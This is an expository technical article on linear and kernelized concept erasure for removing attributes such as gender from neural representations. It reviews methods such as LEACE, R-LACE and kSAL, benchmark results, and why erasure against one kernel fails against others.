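# Kernelized and Nonlinear Concept Erasure

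## What concept erasure is and why linear protection is not enough

Concept erasure removes one chosen piece of information from a neural network's internal data while damaging everything else as little as possible. A network that processes text or images turns each input into a list of numbers, often several hundred long, called the input's *representation*, and computes its output from that list. Representations tend to contain more information than the task needs. The representation of a CV may reveal the applicant's gender, and a system that ranks applicants can end up relying on gender. Fairness is the most common reason for erasure, but a hospital may also want to share representations of X-ray images without disclosing a patient's past treatment, and researchers who study how a model works erase a concept to see how the model's behavior changes.

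### Gender in a biography

In *Bias in Bios*, the field's usual example, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict people's occupations from online biographies, after removing the first sentence, which names the occupation. Recruiting software should identify the occupation without using gender. Deleting first names and words such as *she*, *his* and *mrs* narrowed the gap between men and women in how often the classifiers recognized their occupation. A significant gap remained, and it still correlated with the existing share of women in each occupation, because other words in a biography are also associated with gender. Concept erasure therefore edits the representation instead of the text.

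Suppose BERT, a widely used language model, has turned each biography into a vector x of 768 numbers. The *concept*, or protected attribute, is the labeled property to be removed, here gender. The *erasure function*, or eraser, is a map r that replaces x with r(x). An *adversary* is any classifier trained to predict gender from r(x), and a *probe* is an adversary that researchers train to measure how much information about gender remains. They compare the probe's accuracy with the *chance level*, the accuracy of always guessing the most common concept value. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports a chance level of around 56% for gender in the biographies. *Leakage* is the margin above chance, so a probe that reaches 70% shows a leakage of about 14 points. *Utility* is the useful information that survives, which the biography experiments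 measure by training another classifier to predict occupation from r(x). An eraser that maps every biography to zero has no leakage but also no utility, so judging an eraser requires both measures.

A low probe score does not establish that a concept has been erased, because a better probe might recover more. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a text encoder to defeat an adversary that was learning to recover the writer's race. The adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy on data where chance was 50%, which suggested complete removal. But a new classifier of the same architecture, trained from scratch on the finished representations, reached 56.0% on the same data and 59.7% on tweets held out of the adversarial training. Researchers now train their probes after freezing the eraser, often using several kinds. *Obliviator Reveals the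 Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports the highest accuracy among various nonlinear probes.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Testing probes one by one can never cover every adversary, so theorists look for a guarantee against a whole class of them. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) call a concept *guarded* with respect to a class of classifiers if no classifier in the class predicts it better than a constant guess would. The best-understood class is linear classifiers, such as logistic regression, which multiply each coordinate by a weight, add up the results and decide from the sum.

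For this class there is an exact condition. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that representations linearly guard a concept if and only if every concept class has the same mean representation:

E[X | Z = z] = E[X] for every concept value z,

where X is the representation and Z the concept. They measure "better than a constant guess" by expected loss, for loss functions that are convex in the prediction. With a convex loss, the average loss over several predictions is never lower than the loss of their average.

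If the women's and men's biographies have the same mean vector, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. A linear predictor's average output over each class equals its output at the class mean, so by convexity of the loss, replacing every biography with its class mean can only lower the loss or leave it unchanged. When the means coincide, this replacement turns all biographies into the same point, so the predictor gives them all the same output. Conversely, if the means differ, a small weight along their difference improves on the best constant guess under the standard cross-entropy loss. Equal means are also equivalent to zero covariance between each coordinate of X and each concept label, which is easy to compute and enforce.

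The LEACE eraser (short for least-squares concept erasure) enforces it with the smallest possible change to the representations, in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

The matrix W rescales the centered data to have equal variance in all directions. P then picks out the part that covaries with the concept, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from x. When the concept has two values, LEACE removes a single direction. On BERT representations of the biographies, it reduced logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender to chance, while accuracy at predicting occupation fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

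The guarantee has two limits even against linear adversaries. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the means are equal on the data used to fit the eraser, but only approximately equal on new data. The means are also averages over everyone, so gender can be linearly guarded in the whole set of biographies and still be predictable among the nurses alone, as Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned. He, Li and colleagues found such leakage after LEACE in all four vision models they tested on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs.

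### Two rings

A nonlinear classifier can separate two classes perfectly even when their means are equal. Suppose representations have two coordinates and a concept has two equally common values, A and B. The A points are spread evenly on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and the B points on a circle of radius 3 around the origin. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the covariance between coordinates and labels is zero, P is the zero matrix, and LEACE leaves every point unchanged. The rule "B if x₁² + x₂² is greater than 5" still classifies every point correctly, because the sum is 1 for A points and 9 for B points.

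The rings also show why the phrase "expected loss" matters. Logistic regression on these points predicts a probability of 50% everywhere, as the theorem requires. But a straight line that touches the inner circle has only B points beyond it, about 39% of the outer ring, so the rule "B beyond the line, A elsewhere" is right for about 70% of all points. Ordinary training with a convex loss does not favor that line, but an adversary who maximized accuracy directly could find it.

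A classifier can tell the rings apart by their spread, since the variance of each coordinate is 0.5 on the inner ring and 4.5 on the outer one. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, prove that classifiers with squared terms fail to distinguish the classes only if the classes have the same covariances as well as the same means. The section "Erasing means and covariances" discusses this condition.

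As with the rings, a nonlinear classifier can still recover a concept from real representations after linear erasure. Ravfogel and colleagues applied their linear method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), to word vectors with gender labels. INLP trains a linear classifier for the concept, deletes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy in telling male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

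Whether this matters depends on what uses the representation next. If the eraser sits directly before a network's final layer, which is linear, linear guardedness is the relevant protection. Belrose and colleagues suggest that even deep networks may not need nonlinear erasure, since interpretability research often finds that networks encode their features in linear subspaces. The 85.0% result is a reason for caution, because a very small nonlinear network recovered what a linear method had left behind. Anyone who publishes representations also has no control over which classifiers others will train on them.

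### Kernels

The rule that separated the rings is nonlinear in x₁ and x₂, but it is linear in their squares. This suggests computing a longer vector of features, Φ(x), from each point and working linearly there. Φ is a *feature map*. A *kernel* is a similarity function κ(x, y) that equals the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(y), the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Its advantage is that nobody has to compute the features. The degree-2 polynomial kernel in two dimensions, in its simplest form, is

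κ(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + 1)² = x₁²y₁² + x₂²y₂² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂ + 2x₁y₁ + 2x₂y₂ + 1,

and the six terms on the right are the inner product of two vectors of the form

Φ(x) = (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂, √2·x₁, √2·x₂, 1).

For x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1), the short formula gives (3 + 2 + 1)² = 36. Computing the six terms separately and adding them also gives 9 + 4 + 12 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 36.

In this six-dimensional space the rings no longer share a mean. The inner ring's mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 1) and the outer ring's is (4.5, 4.5, 0, 0, 0, 1), so a linear classifier can separate the rings, and a linear eraser can remove the difference in means.

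A kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, or RKHS, is the set of all functions that are weighted sums of the kernel's features. For the polynomial kernel above, the RKHS contains every quadratic function of two variables. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), has an infinite-dimensional feature space, but this formula gives its value for any two points directly. The *Gram matrix* K of a finite data set contains the kernel's value for every pair of points. For the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 0), the polynomial kernel gives a Gram matrix with the rows (4, 1, 16), (1, 4, 1) and (16, 1, 100).

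An algorithm that uses the data only through inner products can take them from K, and so work in the feature space without computing the feature vectors. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) extends linear erasure to kernels in this way. It frames erasure as a game between an eraser and an adversary, which the next section explains. But the Gram matrix can be very large. For the 258,370 biographies in the training portion of Bias in Bios, it would have some 67 billion entries.

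### Independence

A kernel widens the class of adversaries, but someone still has to choose that class. Statistical independence requires no such choice. The erased representation r(X) is independent of Z when it has the same distribution for every concept value. For example, knowing a person's gender would not change the probability of any erased vector. The rings are as far from independence as possible because their distributions do not overlap.

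*Mutual information* puts a number on the failure. It is the uncertainty about Z, in bits, minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the representation:

I(r(X); Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | r(X)),

where H stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. With equally common labels, the rings carry one full bit about the concept, both before and after LEACE.

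The reason why independence stops every adversary is short. Let g be any classifier at all, linear or not, with unlimited computing power. Its guess g(r(X)) depends on the person only through r(X), so the guess is independent of Z as well. The probability of a correct guess is then

Σ_z P(g(r(X)) = z) · P(Z = z),

a weighted average of the concept values' frequencies, which cannot exceed the largest of them. That largest frequency is the chance level. Quirke and Belrose describe the same goal geometrically, as moving the distributions of all classes onto one common distribution. When the distributions come close without matching, their total variation distance limits what an adversary can gain, as "Certificates that hold for every downstream classifier" explains.

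Chance-level accuracy does not imply that the representation is independent of the concept. For example, if 90% of people share one concept value, the representation might only shift an individual's probability of having that value between 85% and 95%. The best guess is then always the common value, so accuracy stays at 90%, but the mutual information between the representation and the concept is still above zero.

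Making a representation independent of the concept does not ensure that it stays useful, because an eraser that outputs only zeros also achieves independence. Simai and colleagues therefore define the ideal as the representation that has the highest mutual information with the original among all those independent of the concept. This objective needs no labels for occupation or any other task.

### The recurring benchmarks

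Bias in Bios, one of three data sets used often in this literature, contains 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and covers 28 occupations. De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred gender from the pronouns, and they acknowledge that a binary label leaves some people out. The occupations range from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, so a classifier that always answered "professor" would be right about 30% of the time. That is the baseline for utility figures on this benchmark.

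Elazar and Goldberg built the Dial benchmarks from a corpus of 59.2 million tweets, each with a prediction of the author's race based on location and word choice. They kept the confident predictions and used African-American English and Standard American English as proxies for Black and white authors, none of whom reported their own race. The Dial-Sentiment task is to predict whether a tweet is positive or negative, with labels taken from its emojis, and the Dial-Mention task is to predict whether it addresses another user. They deleted the emojis and user names that would have revealed the answers, and balanced the data so that chance accuracy is 50% for both the task and race. Models trained directly on each label reached 67.4% accuracy for sentiment, 81.2% for mention and 83.9% for race. Race is the easiest to predict, partly because its labels derive from the language of the tweets.

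The third data set consists of GloVe vectors, which represent each word the same way in every context. Ravfogel and colleagues ranked the 150,000 most common words by their position along the line from the vector for *she* to the vector for *he*, then took the 7,500 most male-biased, the 7,500 most female-biased and 7,500 neutral ones. Because the labels come from a linear measurement, a linear classifier unsurprisingly separates the male-biased from the female-biased words perfectly before erasure.

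## Erasing a concept inside a kernel feature space

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues remove a concept linearly from approximate kernel features to defeat nonlinear adversaries that use the same kernel as the eraser. They then train a neural network to convert the result back into ordinary representations.

### The linear game

The method builds on R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), which Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. R-LACE treats erasure as a *minimax game*, in which two optimizations push the same loss in opposite directions. The adversary's weights θ change to make the loss in predicting the concept small, while the eraser's projection matrix P changes to make it large:

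min over θ, max over P: Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ),

where xₙ is the n-th representation, yₙ its concept label and ℓ a classification loss such as cross-entropy. P removes k directions from the representation and leaves the other D − k alone, where D is the number of coordinates. When k = 1 and w is a vector of length 1, Px = x − (w·x)w. Limiting the eraser to such projections prevents it from winning by mapping everything to zero.

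If the adversary is a linear regression, the game has an exact solution. The eraser removes the direction in which the representation covaries with the label, and the regression can then do no better than predicting a constant. Ravfogel and colleagues found no exact solution for logistic regression, so they used numerical optimization. The set of projections is hard to search because it is not convex, meaning that the average of two projections is usually not a projection. In two dimensions, for example, averaging the projections onto the horizontal and vertical axes gives a matrix that halves every vector.

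R-LACE therefore enlarges the set to include all such averages. The enlarged set is the *Fantope*, which contains every symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to D − k. (Both papers print this sum as k, which is the correct value for I − P, the matrix of removed directions.)

Training alternates between gradient steps on θ that lower the loss and gradient steps on P that raise it. After each step on P, the algorithm moves P to the nearest point of the Fantope by shifting all its eigenvalues by the same amount and clipping them to [0, 1]. At the end, it builds a true projection from the D − k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

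These alternating steps may never converge, and Ravfogel and colleagues report that their loss did not converge smoothly. They therefore periodically froze P, trained a classifier against it until the classifier stopped improving, and ended the optimization once that classifier did no better than chance.

On the GloVe word vectors, R-LACE brought a linear classifier's accuracy on gender down to about 50% by removing only one direction, while INLP had not reached that level after removing 20. Nonlinear classifiers could still recover gender, as they could after INLP. A support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel and a network with one hidden layer both exceeded 90% accuracy.

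### Replacing inner products with kernels

The game uses the data only through inner products, so a kernel can take their place. Let w now be a direction in the feature space. After the eraser has removed w, the classifier's score for an example x is

θ·Φ(x) − (θ·w)(w·Φ(x)) / (w·w).

Both θ and w may have infinitely many coordinates, which no computer can store. Ravfogel and colleagues get around this with a lemma modeled on the representer theorem, a standard result that expresses the solutions of many kernel problems as weighted sums of the training examples' features. According to the lemma, it is enough to consider

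w = Σₙ αₙΦ(xₙ) and θ = Σₙ βₙΦ(xₙ),

so the unknowns are two lists of N numbers, where N is the number of training examples.

Nothing is lost because the part of θ orthogonal to every training example's features contributes zero to every training score, so it can be dropped. A similar argument applies to w. Removing w only requires the classifier's effective weights to be orthogonal to w. If w had a component outside the span of the training features, the classifier could meet this requirement by adding some of that component to its weights, without changing any training score. Such a w would not hinder the classifier, so the eraser gains nothing by choosing it. The lemma is weaker than the usual representer theorem because it applies only to local optima that the game attains. Representer theorems normally include a regularization term that guarantees an optimum exists, and this game has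 no such term.

With these substitutions, every inner product in the score becomes a sum of kernel values. Ravfogel and colleagues report that the number of operations needed to compute the loss once grows as O(N⁴). The subtracted term in their formula is a double sum over the training examples, and the loss repeats it for each of the N coefficients in β and each of the N examples. For the 7,350 training words in their GloVe experiment, this would be about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations. They consider the exact game infeasible beyond a few hundred examples.

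The double sum is the product of two single sums, θ·w and w·Φ(x), as in the score above. Computing each sum once and reusing it reduces the computation to the order of N². The harder problem is that the exact game is not convex, because α still defines a true projection.

### The Nyström approximation

The Nyström approximation solves both problems by giving each example an explicit, finite feature vector. Any Gram matrix K has the factorization K = UΣUᵀ, where the columns of U are eigenvectors and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the eigenvalues. The inner products between the rows of U√Σ equal the entries of K. Using these rows as the data turns the kernel game into the linear game, so the Fantope relaxation applies as before.

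Factoring the whole matrix K takes on the order of N³ operations. The Nyström method instead approximates K by a matrix of lower rank L, which takes on the order of L³ + L²N operations. Ravfogel and colleagues set L to 1,024, so each word has 1,024 approximate kernel features. For 7,350 words, the full factorization takes about 45 times as many operations.

They are only half right to call the resulting game convex–concave, which is the best-behaved class of minimax problems. The loss is convex in θ for a fixed P, as required, but it is also convex in P for a fixed θ, when it should be concave because P is chosen to maximize it. The relaxation does make the set of matrices to search convex.

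After 35,000 training batches, Ravfogel and colleagues kept the P that had reduced the classifier's accuracy most on validation data. A new linear classifier trained on the erased features then predicted gender with 50.59% accuracy, about the same as always guessing the more common gender (50.58%).

### Mapping the features back

The erased features are of little use to a system that takes 300-dimensional GloVe vectors as input. Such a system needs a *pre-image*, a point in the original space whose kernel features match the erased ones, but often no such point exists.

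For example, the means of the two rings from the previous section differ only along (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) in the six polynomial features, so the eraser removes that direction. It changes the features of the inner-ring point (1, 0) from (1, 0, 0, √2, 0, 1) to (½, −½, 0, √2, 0, 1). No input point has these new features, because the second feature is x₂², which can't be negative.

Vargas and Cotterell (2020) had already faced this problem in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*. They applied kernels to an older debiasing method that finds and removes the main directions of difference between paired words such as *he* and *she*. In most experiments, they avoided pre-images by computing corrected inner products between words and leaving the word vectors unchanged. This works only for classifiers that need only the inner products.

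The kernel versions also brought little benefit over the linear method. Before any correction, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel classified GloVe words as male or female with 97.8% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 75.7% after the linear method, 75.4% after the Gaussian version, and 91.4% after a version with a Laplace kernel, which uses absolute differences instead of squared ones.

Ravfogel and colleagues instead train a neural network f that takes an original representation x and outputs a new vector of the same size. Writing Φ̃ for the Nyström features, they minimize

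‖PΦ̃(x) − Φ̃(f(x))‖² + ‖(I − P)Φ̃(f(x))‖².

The first term is small when the features of the new vector match the erased features of the old one. The second term penalizes any component the new vector still has along the removed direction. The network has two hidden layers, of 512 and 300 units, and a skip connection that adds the input to the output, so it only has to learn the correction. The relative reconstruction error averaged 1.81% over all kernels and runs, and ranged from 0.45% to 7.94%.

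Even a perfect minimizer of this loss can bring the concept back. For the rings, with the exact polynomial features, the loss can be minimized by hand. The best output for each point lies in the same direction from the origin, at a radius of about 0.75 for the inner ring and 1.85 for the outer one. The rings are now closer together, but a classifier with the same polynomial kernel still separates them perfectly, even though no linear classifier could tell them apart in the feature space after erasure. They become separable again because the features that erasure didn't change, such as √2·x₁ and √2·x₂, still depend on the radius.

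### Protection against the same kernel

The main test used GloVe vectors scaled to length 1. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel, including the linear one, predicted a word's gender label with more than 99% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender with one kernel, used the network to map the word vectors back to the original space, and trained an SVM on the result with the same kernel and settings. The SVM used the exact kernel instead of the Nyström approximation. They repeated each experiment four times.

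| Kernel used for erasure and recovery | Settings tried | Mean accuracy on gender | Lowest and highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 18 | 0.59 ± 0.15 | 0.49 to 0.93 |
| Gaussian (RBF) | 3 | 0.69 ± 0.16 | 0.49 to 0.89 |
| Laplace | 3 | 0.75 ± 0.11 | 0.62 to 0.88 |
| Linear | 1 | 0.54 ± 0.02 | – |
| Sigmoid | 4 | 0.49 ± 0.00 | 0.49 throughout |
| Mixture with learned weights | 1 | 0.69 ± 0.01 | – |
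| Mixture with equal weights | 1 | 0.49 ± 0.00 | – |

The large spreads come mostly from the kernel settings, since repeated runs of one setting differed little. Half of the polynomial settings gave an accuracy of 0.49, while the three with degree 3 and the largest scale parameter, γ = 0.15, gave between 0.88 and 0.93. With the Gaussian kernel, accuracy rose from 0.49 at γ = 0.1 to 0.68 at 0.15 and 0.89 at 0.2. The averages therefore combine settings that gave near-complete protection with settings that gave almost none.

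A smaller γ makes these kernels closer to linear. The squared distance between two unit vectors is at most 4, so at γ = 0.1 the Gaussian kernel only takes values between 0.67 and 1, where it is close to a linear function of the inner product. The method thus protected best when the kernel was closest to linear, and linear erasure would probably have achieved some of that success anyway. The sigmoid result also deserves some caution. Its accuracy was exactly 0.49 in every run, which is what a classifier that always gives the same answer would score if slightly fewer than half the test words had that label.

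Since a linear classifier was at chance on the erased Nyström features, the leakage must arise later. It may come from the imperfect mapping back to 300 dimensions or from the change from approximate features to the exact kernel, but the experiment does not separate the two. Adversaries with a different kernel from the eraser's did much better still, up to 98%, as the next section describes.

### Side effects

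Erasure can damage the rest of the representation, and it can leave gender associations that a classifier's accuracy does not capture. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for these associations with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). In one test, the statistic d measures how much closer men's first names are than women's to the names of scientific fields, compared with artistic ones. Erasure reduced d from 1.56 to about 0.74, and the remaining association was no longer significant at the 5% level.

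The fall was almost the same for every kernel, from 0.71 for Laplace to 0.75 for sigmoid, with 0.74 for the linear kernel. Nonlinear erasure had no advantage on this measure. This is less surprising given that WEAT compares words by cosine similarity, which is based on ordinary inner products.

Erasure largely preserved the meanings of words. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, the correlation between the vectors' similarities and the human ratings fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396 after erasure.

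Ravfogel and colleagues also applied the Gaussian version to BERT representations of the Bias in Bios biographies. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 76.93% to 74.19%. This 2.7-point drop is slightly larger than the 2.0-point drop with LEACE on the same task, though the two experiments started from different baselines.

### kSAL: removing covariance directly

A second kernel method does not use the game. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL), a linear method, and a kernel version called kSAL. SAL computes the covariance matrix between the representation's coordinates and the concept labels. A singular value decomposition of this matrix ranks directions in the representation by how strongly they covary with the concept, and SAL projects out the top k.

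SAL removes the leading eigenvectors of ΩΩᵀ, but in a kernel's feature space the covariance matrix Ω may be infinite. kSAL finds these eigenvectors from two finite Gram matrices, K_X for the representations and K_Z for the labels. If w is an eigenvector of K_Z K_X, then the weighted sum of training features Σᵢ wᵢΦ(xᵢ) is an eigenvector of ΩΩᵀ. kSAL computes only the top k of these. It then represents each of the n training examples as a vector, chosen so that the inner products between the vectors are the entries of K_X, and projects these vectors onto the space orthogonal to the k directions, which leaves n − k coordinates.

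kSAL uses no adversary, random starting point or alternating steps. It also needs no pre-image, because it never maps back to the original space. Anyone who uses the output must retrain their classifier on the new vectors, which have nearly as many coordinates as there are training examples.

For a concept with two values, kSAL and the kernelized game still aim at the same condition for linear guardedness. In kSAL the labels are one-hot vectors, so Ω has one column for male-biased words and one for female-biased words. Each column is the sum of the feature vectors in its class. Projecting out both columns moves both class means to zero, which meets the condition.

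The theorem in *LEACE* implies that SAL guarantees linear guardedness whenever it removes every direction that covaries with the concept. It also makes the game unnecessary here, because projecting out the difference between the two class means in the 1,024 Nyström features would linearly guard gender in those features in a single step. In *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019) had already derived an exact solution to a kernelized game, one that is based on regression and does not require the eraser to be a projection.

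Akbari and colleagues also point out that both methods guard only against linear adversaries within the chosen feature space, so a nonlinear classifier on the same features can still recover the concept. On their account, linear erasure of the features would make the representation independent of the concept only if the feature map made the representations approximately Gaussian. In the rings example, even after the eraser has equalized the class means of the polynomial features, the sum of the squares of the fourth and fifth features is 2 for every inner point and 18 for every outer one.

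Shao and colleagues tested kSAL on the GloVe gender task with classifiers that used the same kernel as the eraser. Before removal, accuracy was 100% with a linear kernel, 99.9% with a degree-2 polynomial and 95.7% with a Gaussian. After kSAL removed two directions, accuracy fell to 50.2%, 44.5% and 50.2%, respectively. The test set was balanced, so chance was 50%. Reversing the polynomial classifier's answers would give 55.5% accuracy, so a little information remained. These figures can be compared with the 50.59% that Ravfogel and colleagues measured inside their feature space, but not with the accuracies in the table, which they measured after mapping the words back.

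Removing two directions changed the Gaussian kernel least. The average change in an entry of its Gram matrix was 0.16 times the entries' standard deviation, compared with 0.52 for the polynomial kernel and 0.64 for the linear one.

On the biographies, Shao and colleagues found that the polynomial version of kSAL reduced the gender gap in recognizing occupations from 0.33 to 0.25 and left occupation accuracy at 77%. With the Gaussian kernel, accuracy unexpectedly rose from 61% to 68%, and the gap widened from 0.23 to 0.31. Shao and colleagues had seen this kernel overfit heavily and suggest that accuracy may have risen because kSAL pruned its very rich feature space.

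Limited computing power restricted these experiments to 15,000 training examples, for which kSAL took about five hours on one processor. Linear SAL took less than half a second on the same type of processor for each task that Shao and colleagues timed.

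## Why protection against one kernel does not carry over to others

At some settings, the kernelized game hides gender from an adversary that uses the same kernel as the eraser. Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether this protection could extend to all kernels. Their *exhaustive RKHS hypothesis* holds that the feature space of one particular kernel contains all the information about gender. If so, erasing gender in that space and mapping the word representations back to the original space would stop every adversary, whatever its kernel. By their reasoning, it would also show where the representation encodes gender, because fully removing a concept requires identifying it.

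### The transfer experiment

The experiment used the same seven kinds of kernel as before to erase gender. With different settings for each kernel, this gave 31 erasers. Two of the seven kinds are mixtures, which are weighted sums of the others. One mixture weights them equally, and the other uses weights that an algorithm called EasyMKL chose to predict gender well. Mixtures look promising because adding kernels amounts to joining their feature vectors end to end. If the two classes have equal means in the joined space, they also have equal means in each component's space.

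After mapping the erased word vectors back to 300 dimensions, Ravfogel and colleagues trained eight adversaries on each eraser's output. Seven were SVMs, one for each kind of kernel, and the eighth was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Each adversary had fixed settings, which differed from the eraser's even when both used the same kind of kernel. The table gives the adversaries' accuracy on gender, averaged over each eraser's settings and four runs. Chance accuracy is about 0.50, and before erasure the adversary for every kernel scored above 0.99.

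| Kernel used for erasure | Network | Polynomial | Learned mixture | Gaussian | Laplace | Linear | Equal mixture | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Gaussian | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Laplace | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Linear | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
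| Sigmoid | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Learned mixture | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Equal mixture | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

How accurately gender can be recovered depends on the adversary and hardly at all on the eraser. After each of the 31 erasers, the network recovered gender with 97% accuracy and the polynomial SVM with 98%, even when the eraser was also polynomial. Against the five strongest adversaries, the linear eraser did exactly as well as the polynomial one. Mixtures of kernels offered no better protection than single kernels.

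Three adversaries stayed near chance, or at least well below the others, but they are poor evidence of protection. Ravfogel and colleagues found it surprising that the sigmoid adversary did worse than the linear one. With its settings, the sigmoid adversary was probably a linear classifier that barely fitted its data. On vectors of about length 1, its kernel, tanh(0.01·x·y), is almost exactly the linear kernel divided by 100. For an SVM, this has the same effect as making the penalty for misclassified examples 100 times smaller.

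The equal mixture's failure is harder to explain, because other adversaries found gender in the same vectors. Tuning is again the likely cause. Akbari and colleagues saw something similar with an encoder that had four hidden layers. Neural-network adversaries scored at chance on its output, while a Gaussian SVM reached around 80% accuracy. After the team reduced the number of dimensions, the networks were about as accurate as the SVM.

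### A new kernel brings new features

Ravfogel and colleagues explain the lack of transfer by noting that changing a kernel or its settings changes the feature map. Removing the features that separate the classes in one space may not remove those that separate them in another. For example, a degree-2 polynomial kernel has no products of three coordinates, so a degree-2 eraser does not target information about gender that only such products reveal. The polynomial adversary had degree 3, so it could use these products.

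However, half of the 18 polynomial erasers also had degree 3, so they used the same features as the adversary. For all positive values of γ and α, the features of the kernel (γx·y + α)³ are a constant, the single coordinates, and the products of two and three coordinates. The values of γ and α only change how much weight each group gets. For a vector of length 1, the groups make up the following shares of the feature vector's squared length.

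| Features | Eraser (γ = 0.15, α = 1) | Adversary (γ = 0.5, α = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 65.8% | 5.3% |
| Single coordinates | 29.6% | 26.4% |
| Products of two | 4.4% | 43.9% |
| Products of three | 0.2% | 24.4% |

These shares matter because SVM training penalizes large weights, so an SVM can use a feature without a large penalty only if the kernel makes that feature large. Products make up less than 5% of what this eraser works with but more than two thirds of what the adversary works with, so the adversary can easily use gender information in them that the eraser can almost ignore.

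The shares also help explain why the linear adversary did badly after polynomial erasure. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a degree-2 kernel's features do not generally include the linear ones unless the data have a constant coordinate, but the constant α in their polynomial kernels has the same effect. All their polynomial erasers therefore covered the linear features and gave them far more weight than the products.

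### Nonlinear functions of the same features

Akbari and colleagues warn that protection can fail even if the adversary uses exactly the eraser's features, because linear erasure leaves nonlinear functions of those features available. The two rings show that this failure can be complete.

The previous section found that the features √2·x₁ and √2·x₂ still reveal the radius after erasure. The simpler kernel (x·y)² does not have them. Its features are

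Φ(x) = (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂).

The inner ring, of radius 1, has the mean (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the outer ring, of radius 3, has the mean (4.5, 4.5, 0). The means differ only along (1, 1, 0), so the eraser projects out that direction by subtracting the average of the first two features from each of them:

PΦ(x) = ((x₁² − x₂²)/2, (x₂² − x₁²)/2, √2·x₁x₂).

Both rings now have the mean (0, 0, 0), and no linear predictor on these features has a lower expected loss than a constant guess. But the squared length of the remaining vector is

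‖PΦ(x)‖² = (x₁² − x₂²)²/2 + 2x₁²x₂² = (x₁² + x₂²)²/2.

Since x₁² + x₂² is the squared radius r², the length is r²/√2. This is about 0.71 for every inner point and 6.36 for every outer point. For example, (1, 0) becomes (0.5, −0.5, 0), and (0, 3) becomes (−4.5, 4.5, 0). The rule "outer ring if the length exceeds 3" classifies every point correctly.

The erased points form two new rings. A point at angle t on an original ring lands at angle 2t on a circle in the plane that remains. The outer ring, which was 3 times as large as the inner one, is now 9 times as large. Applying the same kernel and erasure to the new rings produces another pair, with a ratio of 81. Every round meets the condition for linear guardedness but leaves the concept fully recoverable.

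Akbari and colleagues made one exception, for approximately Gaussian features. Two jointly Gaussian variables are independent whenever their covariance is zero, and linear erasure makes the covariance zero. They take this point from Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), who in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* measure dependence by the covariance between each coordinate of a representation and nonlinear functions of the concept. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that this measure captures every kind of dependence if the representation is a low-dimensional projection of high-dimensional data, because such projections tend to be approximately Gaussian. Otherwise, it only detects whether the representation's mean changes with the concept.

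That argument does not apply to either kernel eraser, because the kernelized game keeps 1,023 of 1,024 directions and kSAL keeps nearly as many coordinates as there are training examples. Gaussian features alone would also not be enough. The features and the concept must be *jointly* Gaussian, which can be only approximately true of a concept with two values. For example, suppose a representation is a single number from the standard normal distribution, and the concept is whether the number lies within 0.674 of zero. The two classes are equally likely and both have a mean of zero, so linear erasure changes nothing, even though the number fully determines the concept.

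### One direction is a small edit

Ravfogel and colleagues removed a single direction in every experiment. Removing one direction is enough to make the class means equal for a concept with two values, but it leaves almost the whole feature space for a nonlinear adversary to search. Erasure also changed the word vectors little. After polynomial erasure, 25 of 30 randomly chosen words kept the same three nearest neighbors, though sometimes in a different order. The neighbors of *gender* changed from *sexual*, *male* and *age* to *male*, *differences* and *age*.

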